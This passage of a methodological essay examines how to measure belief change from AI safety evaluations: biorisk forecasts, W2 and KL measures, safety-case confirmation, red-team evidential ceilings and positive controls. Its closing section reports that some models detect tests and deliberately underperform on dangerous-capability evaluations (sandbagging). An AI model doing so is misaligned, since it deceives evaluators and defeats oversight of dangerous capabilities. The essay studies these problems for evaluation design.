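The two surveys had different samples, so their results don't show that the experts contradicted their earlier answers. The later survey had its own mix of superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and may have included many people who would never have answered 1.5% to the earlier question. The medians also need not describe any one person, because the forecaster who gave the median answer to the unconditional question can be far from the median on the conditional one.

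Even with identical samples, there would be innocent explanations. Some respondents may not have heard about o3's result or may have doubted it, and others may have taken new safeguards into account. In the earlier study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

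A hypothetical result also implies more than it states. Anyone who gave the median answers must have given the condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. To imagine something that unlikely, people may have pictured AI advancing quickly in every area. When o3 passed this one test, they did not have to believe that AI was advancing that quickly in the other areas too.

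The later survey contains a similar puzzle. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices to succeed with AI and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. But when asked to suppose that 25% succeeded in 2026, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.7%. This may be partly because the hypothetical result was a fivefold uplift, about twice what forecasters had expected from the real trial. People who answer several hypothetical questions in a row may also exaggerate the differences between their answers.

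Only a comparison of each person's conditional forecast with the same person's later revision can settle the matter, and the institute has not published one. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, made that comparison in another field. In the first phase, psychologists read about published findings and gave the probability that each effect was more than trivially small. Some of them also read the plans for large replication studies and predicted how various results would change their minds. A year or more later, 1,096 psychologists saw the actual results and answered again. These are the average probabilities:

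| Direction of the new evidence | Before | Predicted | After | Calculated by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a real effect | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| For a real effect | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their beliefs slightly more than they had predicted when the evidence went against an effect, and considerably more when it supported one. This is encouraging for anyone who wants forecasters to commit, before an evaluation, to how much they would change their beliefs. But in neither case did the psychologists' beliefs come close to the calculated answer, and experts judging a catastrophe may not behave like psychologists judging ordinary findings.

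### Elicited and calculated posteriors

An elicited posterior is what people say they believe after seeing a result. A calculated posterior is what they should believe according to Bayes' rule, given their stated prior and the result. The fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is a change in elicited beliefs.

McDiarmid needed only two answers from each psychologist to calculate a posterior: a best guess of the effect size, in standard deviations, and the probability that the effect exceeded 0.1. If the prior is normal, these answers determine its standard deviation. Someone with a best guess of 0.25 and a probability of 85% has a prior of N(0.25, 0.145). Suppose the replication finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The posterior is then N(0.07, 0.05), the probability of a non-trivial effect (above 0.1) falls to 27%, and the W2 distance between prior and posterior is 0.20.

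Answers to the same two questions could replace the assumed standard deviation of 0.7 in the analysis of the biology trial. A forecaster who expects AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and sees a 12% chance that it does not help, has a prior with that standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. If that chance were 5%, the standard deviation would be 0.49, and if it were 20%, 0.96.

The psychologists were not necessarily irrational to stop so far short of the calculated figures, because the calculation assumes that they fully trusted the replication. If the person in the example allows for an unknown bias with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the model of Mikhaeil and colleagues, the calculated probability is 61% instead of 27%, and W2 falls to 0.14. McDiarmid partly checked whether distrust explained the gap by looking only at cases where the psychologists had given the replication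 the best possible ratings. In these cases the psychologists moved further, to 17% when the evidence went against an effect, but the calculated figure was 4%. Distrust therefore explains some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

The forecasters in the biology survey seem less slow to update their beliefs. Suppose one of them expected 27% of novices to succeed with AI, and was about as confident as if they had already seen ten participants. Adding the trial's four successes among 77 people gives (2.7 + 4)/(10 + 77), or 7.7%. If the forecaster had been as confident as if they had seen 30 participants, the result would be 11.3%. The survey's median forecast of 7% is close to the first figure, but it was for the newer models of 2026. Either the respondents thought a year of progress would hardly matter, or they changed their beliefs more than their priors justified.

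An elicited posterior shows how people's opinions changed after a study, including the effects of their mistakes and anything else they heard in the meantime. A calculated posterior isolates the study's effect, but how well it does so depends on the prior and on how trustworthy the data are assumed to be. A large gap between the two is a reason to ask respondents how they interpreted the result.

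### Asking for a whole distribution

Whichever kind of posterior an evaluator prefers, computing W2 requires more than a best guess from each person. Vivalt and Coville asked people to spread probability over ranges of possible effects, showed them evidence, and asked them to do it again. An evaluator can use such answers to compute a distance for each person without assuming that beliefs follow a normal curve, although about 79% of the respondents' distributions were consistent with one. The median interview took 32 minutes, and an interviewer helped for much of it.

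It is better to ask forecasters about a repeat of the trial than about the trial itself. The outcome of a repeat stays uncertain, so forecasts made after the trial reflect what people have concluded about how much AI helps. Everyone knows the original trial's result once it is out, so a prediction of it has no useful posterior, and the distance from the prior to that result would only measure the prediction's error. To isolate what forecasters learned about the 2025 models, the question should specify the same models, but the institute asked about newer ones.

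The main result of Vivalt and Coville's experiment is that people update their beliefs in biased ways, which is a reason for caution about elicited distances. The experiment randomly varied whether the evidence was better or worse than a person had expected, and whether its confidence interval was wide or narrow. People gave more weight to good news than to bad news. They also gave too little weight to the width of the interval, although the evidence for this was weaker and not statistically significant in every analysis. In a simulation based on the results, someone with both biases who read six studies would expect an effect 9% larger than Bayes' rule implies, with a 95% interval 31% narrower.

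For evaluators, insensitivity to precision would be the more serious of the two. The value of a null result depends heavily on its standard error, as the citizenship trial and the second lawn-sign experiment showed. If readers change their beliefs about as much after an imprecise study as after a precise one, the two studies will get similar scores in a survey of those beliefs. Vivalt and Coville found that people came closer to Bayes' rule when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, and evaluators could easily present their results the same way.

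Individual answers were also very noisy. Under the normal rule, a person's new mean should lie between the old mean and the evidence, but it did in only 55% of responses. The rest overshot the evidence or moved away from it. Random errors increase the average distance, since a distance cannot be negative. If every stated mean contains an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, two answers from someone who has learned nothing will typically differ by about 4 points. A group that answers twice without new evidence would show how much of the measured movement is noise.

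### Testing for too much movement

We can check whether people's beliefs move too much even without knowing what evidence they saw. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) define the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event as p(1 − p), where p is the probability a person assigns to it, and the movement of a belief as the sum of its squared changes. They prove that for someone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A person who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is therefore probably overreacting.

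Suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. The initial probability is 1/4, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the tosses are heads and then tails, the belief goes from 1/4 to 1/2 to 0, and the movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. Two heads also give 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to 0 and the movement is 1/16. All four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

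Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people whose beliefs moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal, excluding very rapid price changes.

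We cannot use the test to judge whether the biology forecasters overreacted. A change from 0.3% to 0.2% has a movement of one millionth, while the uncertainty falls by about one thousandth. Though it resembles a huge underreaction, this gap is normal for a rare event, because nearly all the expected movement comes from the small chance that the outbreak occurs and the probability jumps to 100%. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before using the standard form of the test, and 65 people who each moved by 0.1 percentage points would have a total movement of less than 0.0001.

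A version for continuous quantities would be more useful to evaluators. On average, the squared change in a person's mean should equal the fall in their variance. For the security team in the first section, which expected an uplift of 12 points, the squared change was 52 and the variance fell by 29. A single result can easily produce such a difference by chance. But if a group's squared changes exceeded its falls in variance by this much across dozens of evaluations, the group would be overreacting and its W2 scores would be too high.

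Errors in the answers can produce the same pattern. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied belief-movement tests to AI models choosing chemistry and biology experiments. It found that noise in the measured beliefs makes even a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact, but the models still overreacted after a correction for this noise. Surveys of human experts need a similar adjustment, especially when people are guessing at very small probabilities.

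Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. This could explain why geopolitical forecasters showed excess movement while McDiarmid's psychologists were cautious. The forecasters mostly see a stream of small news items, while the psychologists saw large replications. If the pattern holds for AI evaluations, elicited distances will overstate how much small, noisy trials teach and understate how much large, precise ones do.

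## Other measures of belief change, and what each one misses

The previous section's test for excess movement measures a change in belief by its square, not by W2. Statisticians, philosophers and safety engineers have proposed many other measures, and two reasonable ones can rank the same studies in opposite orders.

### Lindley's information

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring what a study teaches by how much it reduces entropy, which is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The entropy of a normal distribution is the logarithm of its standard deviation plus a constant. When the prior and posterior are both normal, the reduction is therefore

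Lindley's information = ln(s₀/s₁)

Halving the standard deviation always scores ln 2, or 0.69, whatever it was to begin with.

This formula leaves out the means, which is why Mikhaeil and Green reject the measure. Four of the five readers of the biology trial in the earlier table had priors with a standard deviation of 0.7, so Lindley's information is 0.42 for all four, although their W2 distances ranged from 0.38 to 0.86. It would still have been 0.42 if the trial had found a tenfold uplift with the same standard error. The measure can also be negative. If doubts about past research widen a belief from N(0, 5) to N(0, 10), the score is −0.69.

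### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the posterior and prior densities at each value, and averages it using the posterior probabilities. For normal distributions,

KL = ½ × [(m₁ − m₀)²/s₀² + s₁²/s₀² − ln(s₁²/s₀²) − 1]

Swapping the prior and posterior gives a different number, so Mikhaeil and Green add the two directions together to get a symmetrised version. This table compares the measures on their four hypothetical studies, which all start from N(0, 10):

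| Posterior | W2 | Lindley | KL | Symmetrised KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(5, 5) | 7.1 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 1.75 |
| N(5, 2.5) | 9.0 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 9.16 |
| N(3, 5) | 5.8 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 1.35 |
| N(0, 1) | 9.0 | 2.30 | 1.81 | 49.0 |

(Mikhaeil and Green print 1.37 for the second Lindley value, but ln 4 is 1.39.)

The measures differ most on the second and fourth studies, which tie on W2. W2 depends on the absolute change in standard deviation, which is 7.5 for the second study and 9 for the fourth, and the second study's shift in the mean offsets its smaller change. The other measures depend on the relative change, and the standard deviation shrinks fourfold in the second study and tenfold in the fourth.

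If another study then narrowed N(0, 1) to N(0, 0.1), Lindley's information would be 2.30 again, but W2 would be only 0.9. An evaluator who wants to know whether uplift is nearer 2 points or 12 gains little from that extra precision, so W2 seems the better measure. Someone estimating a physical constant might reasonably prefer Lindley's.

The symmetrised score of 49 exaggerates the contrast between the second and fourth studies. About 47 of it comes from the reverse direction, which measures how badly the posterior would describe values drawn from the prior. A value of 10 is unremarkable under N(0, 10) but lies ten standard deviations from the centre of N(0, 1). The fourth study scores more than five times as much as the second on the symmetrised measure, but 1.7 times as much in the ordinary direction.

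If the prior is right about which results are likely, the ordinary KL divergence equals Lindley's information on average. The expected squared change in the mean is then s₀² − s₁², and substituting this into the KL formula cancels every term except ln(s₀/s₁). The two measures therefore agree when researchers plan a study and differ only once the result is in. A KL higher than Lindley's information then means that the mean moved further than people should have expected. For the security team that expected an uplift of 12 points, KL is 1.12 and Lindley's information is 0.80. In all four hypothetical studies KL is the lower of the two, so none of those results was especially surprising.

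### Units, distances and thresholds

KL divergence doesn't depend on units or on the choice between a probability and its logarithm. In the earlier example of a forecaster whose uncertainty about an annual risk halves around a median of 1%, the normalised W2 is 0.50 on the logarithmic scale and 0.83 on the probability scale, while KL is 0.32 on both. Lindley's information does depend on the scale. If the median falls from 1% to 0.1% and the spread of the logarithm stays the same, Lindley's information is zero on the logarithmic scale and 2.30 on the probability scale.

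This independence also means that KL does not reflect how far apart the possible values are. For the forecaster who gave equal probability to uplifts of 0, 4, 8 and 12 points, KL is 0.69 whether the posterior is evenly split between 0 and 4 or between 0 and 12, because each posterior doubles two probabilities and eliminates the other two. W2 is 4.9 points in the first case and 2.8 in the second.

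KL also becomes infinite if people later give some probability to a value they had ruled out. Bayes' rule never leads to such a change, but survey respondents can easily make one. The symmetrised version is infinite in the opposite case too, when people rule out a value they had thought possible. Helin and colleagues say one advantage of Wasserstein distances is that they remain well defined even when two distributions do not overlap.

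For decisions that depend on a threshold, however, KL gives a guarantee that W2 does not. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can change by at most √(KL/2). If KL is 0.02, the probability that uplift exceeds 10 points, or any other limit, has changed by at most 10 percentage points. In the earlier example, beliefs moved from N(9.9, 0.05) to N(10.1, 0.05), which meant the model had almost certainly crossed the threshold. W2 was only 0.2 points, but KL was 8, large enough to give a clear warning.

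Mikhaeil and Green say that KL lacks the general decision-theoretic foundation of the Wasserstein distances. This is true in that a small W2 limits the change in expected loss even for unbounded losses, which Pinsker's inequality does not cover. But Frankel and Kamenica show that KL equals the value of news to someone who must report probabilities and is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. W2, as we saw, is not the value of news in any decision problem.

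The choice of measure can also change which study an evaluator would run. Helin and colleagues warn that maximising expected KL can favour an imaging design that reconstructs one pixel perfectly and leaves the rest very uncertain. Suppose evaluators want to know the uplift on two unrelated tasks, each with a prior standard deviation of 10 points. One plan would reduce the first standard deviation to 0.01 and leave the second at 10. Another would reduce both to 1. The expected KL is 6.9 for the first plan and 4.6 for the second. Under the normal rule, the expected squared W2 for each task is 2s₀(s₀ − s₁), which adds up to 200 for the first plan and 360 for the second. Expected KL therefore favours the first plan, while expected squared W2 favours the second, which most evaluators would surely choose.

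### Yes-or-no claims in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) study an argument that an AI system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They use a method from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that measures how much each piece of evidence E adds to the probability of a claim C. A high probability after the evidence doesn't show that E added much, because C may already have been probable before.

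Barrett and colleagues give two measures:

Keynes = ln[P(C|E)/P(C)]

Eells = P(C|E) − P(C)

The first measure appeared in John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* in 1921. The Informational Turn's *Confirmation Measures and Transmitted Information* points out that information theorists later used much the same formula to measure the information a signal transmits.

*Assurance 2.0* traces a third measure to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false:

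Good = ln[P(E|C)/P(E|not C)]

This equals the change in the logarithm of the claim's odds. Here are the three measures for some invented changes in belief:

| Claim | Change in probability | Keynes | Eells | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | 50% to 90% | 0.59 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| The model is safe | 90% to 98% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.69 |
| The model is dangerous | 10% to 2% | −1.61 | −0.08 | −1.69 |

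The last two rows describe the same change in belief, but the Keynes measure is about 19 times as large when the claim is about danger. A developer could make the same evidence look weak or strong by rewording the claim. The measure is especially unhelpful for claims that already seem probable, since a claim that starts at 90% cannot score above 0.11 even if the evidence proves it.

Replacing a claim with its negation only changes the sign of the Eells measure. But the measure gives the same score to a rise in the probability of safety from 50% to 58% as to a rise from 90% to 98%, although the first cuts the probability of danger by about a sixth and the second cuts it by four-fifths. Good's measure distinguishes them, with scores of 0.32 and 1.69. The Eells measure is the right one for calculating expected harm, which is proportional to the probability of danger. For a yes-or-no claim, W2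 is the square root of the absolute value of the Eells score.

Another popular measure, due to John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, turns the same likelihoods into a score between −1 and 1:

[P(E|C) − P(E|not C)] / [P(E|C) + P(E|not C)]

*Assurance 2.0* applies it to software that has passed its tests. If nobody has shown that the requirements are sound and that the testers can recognise a wrong output, the score is zero, because the software might have passed whether or not it was safe.

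Safety cases usually combine several pieces of evidence, and the value of a second piece depends on how much it overlaps with the first. Barrett and colleagues write the proportional increase in confidence as

P(C|E₁ and E₂)/P(C|E₁) = P(E₂|C and E₁)/P(E₂|E₁)

A second piece of evidence supports a claim most if it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but expected if the claim were also true. One example is the claim that a company would detect every new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack within a day. The company could monitor criminal discussions online and collect reports from other firms' security teams.

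Suppose evidence about the first source has raised the claim's probability to 80%, and evidence about the second has a 95% chance of being reassuring if the claim is true. If the two sources mostly catch the same attacks, the second piece of evidence might have an 85% chance of being reassuring even if the claim is false, and the claim's probability would then rise only to 82%. If the sources catch different attacks and that chance is 30%, the probability would rise to 93%.

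Even a large change in belief can leave a claim too weak to rely on. Barrett and colleagues found that a fragment of a safety case with seven components needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, assuming that the components were independent and all had to hold. With 90% confidence in each, overall confidence would be only 48%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that how much support is enough depends on how dangerous the system is, but neither their paper nor the method it applies sets a threshold.

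### Does learning add up?

Lindley wanted a measure that adds up over studies, so that the information from two studies in sequence equals the information from both together. His is the only measure in his framework that does so, apart from a choice of units and given a mild continuity condition. For the four lawn-sign experiments, the scores are 1.13, 0.04, 0.69 and 0.04, and their sum of 1.90 matches the score for going directly from the first prior to the last posterior. The W2 distances, by contrast, add up to more than the direct distance.

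Lindley scores are additive, so their total is the same whatever order the studies come in, but each study's share of that total still depends on the order, as it does with W2. The third lawn-sign experiment scored 0.69 but would have scored 1.73 if it had come first.

The difference in totals can be large. Suppose the researchers in the security team's trial had published their data in two equal halves, with estimates of −3 and 9 points and a standard error of 4.2 for each. After both halves, the team's belief would still be N(4.8, 2.7), and Lindley's information would still total 0.80. But if the estimate of −3 came first, the team's mean would fall from 12 to 2 and then rise to 4.8. The two W2 distances would add up to 13.2 points, compared with 7.9 for a single publication. If the estimate of 9 came first, they would add up to 8.5.

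Mikhaeil and Green defend giving credit for such detours. They point out that under a cumulative measure, a field that abandoned a belief and later returned to it would count as having learned nothing. In their view, additivity tacitly assumes that each study brings researchers closer to the truth. Researchers can't ensure this, because they don't know the bias of every study and have only their current beliefs, which a later critique may overturn.

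The reply shows that W2 can be a sensible record of how opinion changed. It is less convincing as an argument against additivity, because anyone can calculate Lindley's information from the prior and posterior without knowing the truth. The oracle is needed only to interpret greater certainty as progress. The two-part trial also contains only noise, with no major change in method to justify the extra credit. When several results arrive close together, it is better to report the direct distance between the beliefs before the first result and those after the last.

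Frankel and Kamenica require that the order of the news not change the average total. They call this order-invariance, and it is weaker than Lindley's additivity. They do not require the total to be the same in both orders for every pair of results, because a measure that met that requirement, was never negative and scored no change as zero would always be zero.

As a metric, W2 fails even this weaker condition, and squaring it does not help. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 6, and two studies have standard errors of 3 and 6. These are the expected totals:

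| Measure | Precise study first | Imprecise study first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared W2 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 42.6 |
| Squared change in mean | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| KL | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last two measures pass because, on average, the squared change in the mean equals the fall in variance and KL equals the fall in entropy. Frankel and Kamenica prove that every measure equal to the value of news in some decision problem also equals, on average, the fall in some kind of uncertainty.

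Frankel and Kamenica also prove that the only payment schemes that never reward delay are those based on the value of news in some decision problem. In the table, an evaluator paid by squared W2 would expect to earn more by holding back the first study and publishing both together. Payment by W2 itself could reward publishing in instalments, as in the two-part trial. Neither would be a good basis for payment in AI safety, where early warnings matter.

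### When an evaluation moves everyone towards error

The most serious objection to W2 is that a misleading evaluation can score as highly as a sound one, as the first section noted. Suppose the security team's trial estimated the uplift at 3 points because the participants had too little time to learn to use the AI assistant, and the true uplift is 12 points. The team's initial mean was exactly right, but the trial moved its belief to N(4.8, 2.7). The W2 is 7.9 points, the same as if the true uplift had been 3.

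The expected error calculated earlier, which is the distance from the team's beliefs to certainty about the true value, does show the harm. It rises by over a quarter if the truth is 12 points and falls by more than two-thirds if the truth is 3.

Switching to another measure does not solve the problem. Lindley's information is 0.80 and KL is 1.12 whether the true uplift is 3 points or 12. The Keynes, Eells and Good measures have the same weakness when the probabilities used are mistaken. Lindley's measure may be the most misleading, since people tend to read a reduction in uncertainty as an improvement.

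In *Information and Inaccuracy*, Roche and Shogenji connect information with truth by interpreting mutual information, the average KL divergence over possible results, as a reduction in expected inaccuracy. This explains why people should normally want more information. But they calculate the expectation from their own assumptions, so a team that trusts a flawed trial will wrongly expect to become more accurate.

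Mikhaeil and colleagues show in a simulation how such an error can last. The first ten studies use a method with a hidden bias, and the next twenty use an accurate one. If researchers initially trust the old method, they become confident in a wrong answer. The eleventh study introduces the better method, and its influence depends on how much researchers doubt the old one by then. Theoretical criticism of the old method can therefore make the eleventh study more influential without adding any data. A conventional meta-analysis gives that study no special weight, whereas its W2 score can be high. But the earlier studies that misled researchers also keep the W2 scores they received for changing beliefs.

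Mikhaeil and Green again reply that nobody has access to the truth when a study appears. This is a good reason not to require a measure of learning to verify that what was learned is true. But it does not justify treating a high score as a sign of quality, especially in AI safety, where a developer may benefit from a falsely reassuring result. The word "learning" encourages that mistake, and "belief change" is a more accurate name for what W2 measures.

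Evaluators can reduce the problem by allowing for bias before they calculate the posterior. If the security team thought the trial might have a bias with a standard deviation of 6 points, its posterior would be N(8, 4.5) and its W2 would fall from 7.9 to 4.3 points. This protects only against flaws that people already suspect.

Mikhaeil and Green acknowledge that studies could also be scored again later, treating the consensus at that point as the truth. If we take the final posterior as the truth about lawn signs, the four experiments brought beliefs closer to it by about 3.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 points. These scores add up to the direct distance from the first prior to the final posterior, and a study that moved beliefs away from the consensus would have a negative score. However, the scores would change whenever the consensus did, and the consensus could be wrong.

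### Choosing a measure

The best choice depends on what an evaluator wants to know:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How far did beliefs about uplift move, in percentage points? | W2 |
| How much more certain did people become? | Lindley's information |
| Could the probability of crossing a threshold have changed much? | KL divergence |
| How strongly does the evidence support a yes-or-no claim? | Good's log likelihood ratio |
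| How much did the probability of harm change? | Eells |
| Did beliefs become more accurate? | Distance to the true value, once someone knows it |

For an uplift trial, W2 is a sensible main figure because percentage points have a practical meaning and both the mean and the spread matter. KL is worth adding when a decision depends on a threshold. There is little reason to use the symmetrised version, which the reverse direction can dominate, or the Keynes measure, which depends on how the claim is worded. If evaluators publish the full prior and posterior, readers can calculate any of the first five measures, so publishing both distributions is more important than choosing the perfect measure.

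## What limits how far a null result can move belief

Every measure in the previous section compares a prior with a posterior. Under Bayes' rule, the two can be far apart only if the result would have been improbable under some possibility that people took seriously. Many reassuring results in AI safety do not meet this condition. A dangerous model may also produce no harmful output if the test is short, the testers lack skill or the model detects that it is being tested.

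### What a clean run of prompts is worth

Suppose evaluators send a model n prompts and see no harmful output, which is one kind of null result. If each response has an independent probability p of being harmful, a clean run has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses this to compare an elevated harm rate pᵤ with an acceptable rate pₛ. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is

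Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the model has the elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the new odds, so a ratio of 0.1 cuts them tenfold.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the other is 0.05%, the chance of a clean run is 59% under the elevated rate and 77% under the other, so Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally probable would lower the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the chances of a clean run are 0.5% and 7.4%, Λ₀ is 0.07, and the same person would lower that probability from 50% to 7%.

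To reach a chosen likelihood ratio τ, evaluators need about

n ≈ −ln τ / [pᵤ × (1 − r)]

prompts, where r is pₛ/pᵤ. The paper sets r at one half because developers most often claim to have halved a harm rate. A more favourable comparison does not rescue the small test. If the alternative to 0.1% is a rate of exactly zero, 520 clean prompts still give a ratio of only 0.59.

We can also express a clean run as a Wasserstein distance. Suppose an evaluator's prior for the harm rate is exponential with mean m, the lopsided shape used earlier for beliefs about uplift. For small rates, a clean run leaves the shape unchanged and shrinks every value by the factor 1/(1 + nm), so

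normalised W2 = √2 × nm/(1 + nm)

The product nm is the number of harmful outputs the evaluator expected to see. If it is far below one, seeing none is unsurprising and barely changes the evaluator's belief.

| Elevated rate, and prior mean for W2 | Λ₀ for 520 clean prompts | Normalised W2 for 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 1.19 | 458 |
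| 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.48 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.07 | 46,049 |

These figures overstate how informative real benchmarks are, because many of a benchmark's prompts often come from a few templates. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little evidence. If the prompts come in families of ten and responses within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide as much information as roughly 274 independent ones. At a rate of 1%, Λ₀ then rises from 0.07 to about 0.25.

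Evaluators also need to say what they are counting. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic gave four bad results among 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. About 1.2% of prompts therefore led to a bad result, but the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users, cannot be calculated from the report.

### The evidential ceiling

A finite testing budget limits how far any one result can shift the odds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this limit the evidential ceiling, and defines it separately for results that point towards safety and results that point towards danger. With a fixed set of prompts, a clean run is the most reassuring result possible, so the ceiling for safety is Λ₀ at the largest n the budget allows.

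If evaluators can run 100,000 independent prompts, a clean run cannot halve the odds that the rate of harmful outputs is elevated when the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. It cannot cut the odds tenfold when that rate is below about one in 22,000. Rates that low can still matter, because an attacker can automate requests and keep the one answer that works. Nobody has established whether current models give harmful help with biological or chemical weapons this rarely, so this limit may not apply to them.

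Averaging or relabelling the scores cannot raise this limit, because processing data never adds information about what produced it. A scoring rule that also counts borderline responses can help, because more responses then count as harmful and finding none is more surprising. But a run with no harmful responses is then evidence about a milder kind of harm.

The paper also shows when a clean run is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the alternative is 0.05%, one harmful output in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54, whereas a clean run divides them by 1.30. The clean run becomes the stronger evidence when the elevated rate is above about 0.13%, and at 1% it carries 1.4 times as much information as a single harmful output. At 1%, both results favour the safer hypothesis, because a model with that rate should produce about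 five harmful outputs in 520 prompts.

One reproducible example of a harmful output nearly settles whether a model can produce it at all, but if the output is rare, a test run without one is very weak evidence that the model can't. Krueger's view that tests can show danger but not safety is therefore close to right about whether a model can produce a harmful output, but too strong about how often it does.

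### Why a null result needs a positive control

Skilled testers can get more from a null result than a fixed list of prompts can. Let q₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign draws out harm from a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it appears to do so from an acceptable one. If n separate campaigns all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, a single failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.11, about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. With q₁ still at 90% but q₀ at 85%, five failed campaigns give only 0.13. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a test is good, because when a method succeeds against nearly every model, its failure against one provides little evidence about that model.

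Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each on the previous reply, those prompts are not independent attempts. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch.

Evaluators can measure q₁ with a positive control, a model that they know has the dangerous capability. They run the same procedure on it and record how often they succeed. Suppose they succeed in three attempts out of ten. A failed attempt on a new model then has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.7, so it can lower the odds of danger by at most 30%, even if the procedure never gives a false alarm. Without the control, nobody knows whether q₁ is 30% or 90%, so nobody can tell how far a null result should lower the odds. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never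 publish the success rate.

Uplift trials have a related difficulty, because the task itself has to separate people who have useful help from people who don't. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. (The paper's counts for the internet group after a second attempt disagree, with one passage implying two successes and another giving three.)

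An exact one-sided test of the first attempts gives a P value of 0.26. With one success in the internet group, the result would have been significant only if all five people with AI had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the samples are too small, and that researchers should instead record in detail where people succeed and fail. That is good advice for finding out how AI helps, but ten people are still too few to show much about the size of the effect. If we use the forecasters' prior from the larger biology trial, N(0.81, 0.7) for the logarithm of the risk ratio, the pilot's normalised W2 is only about 0.24.

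They also found their task too easy, partly because staff helped anyone who got stuck, and recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI. This advice can fail, as it did in the Active Site trial, where hardly anyone completed the core tasks with or without AI, which left nine successes to compare.

A third group with an experienced human tutor would have been a positive control. If tutored novices had often succeeded, the null result would have shown that AI helped much less than a tutor. If they had mostly failed too, we would know that eight weeks was too short for almost any help to show up in the primary outcome.

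The same doubt can apply to a whole body of evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report.

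An example with invented numbers shows how much that reservation can limit the change in belief. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that a reassuring report would appear 95% of the time if the risk were low. If the same report would appear only 5% of the time when the risk is high, reading it should lower the 10% to 0.6%. If it would appear 60% of the time, reading it should lower the 10% only to 6.6%.

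### Models that suspect a test

A positive control can also mislead, because the new model may behave differently from the reference model when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) describes how some models can adjust their answers when they suspect a test, including by deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, expects the problem to become harder to detect as models improve, because they should also get better at concealment.

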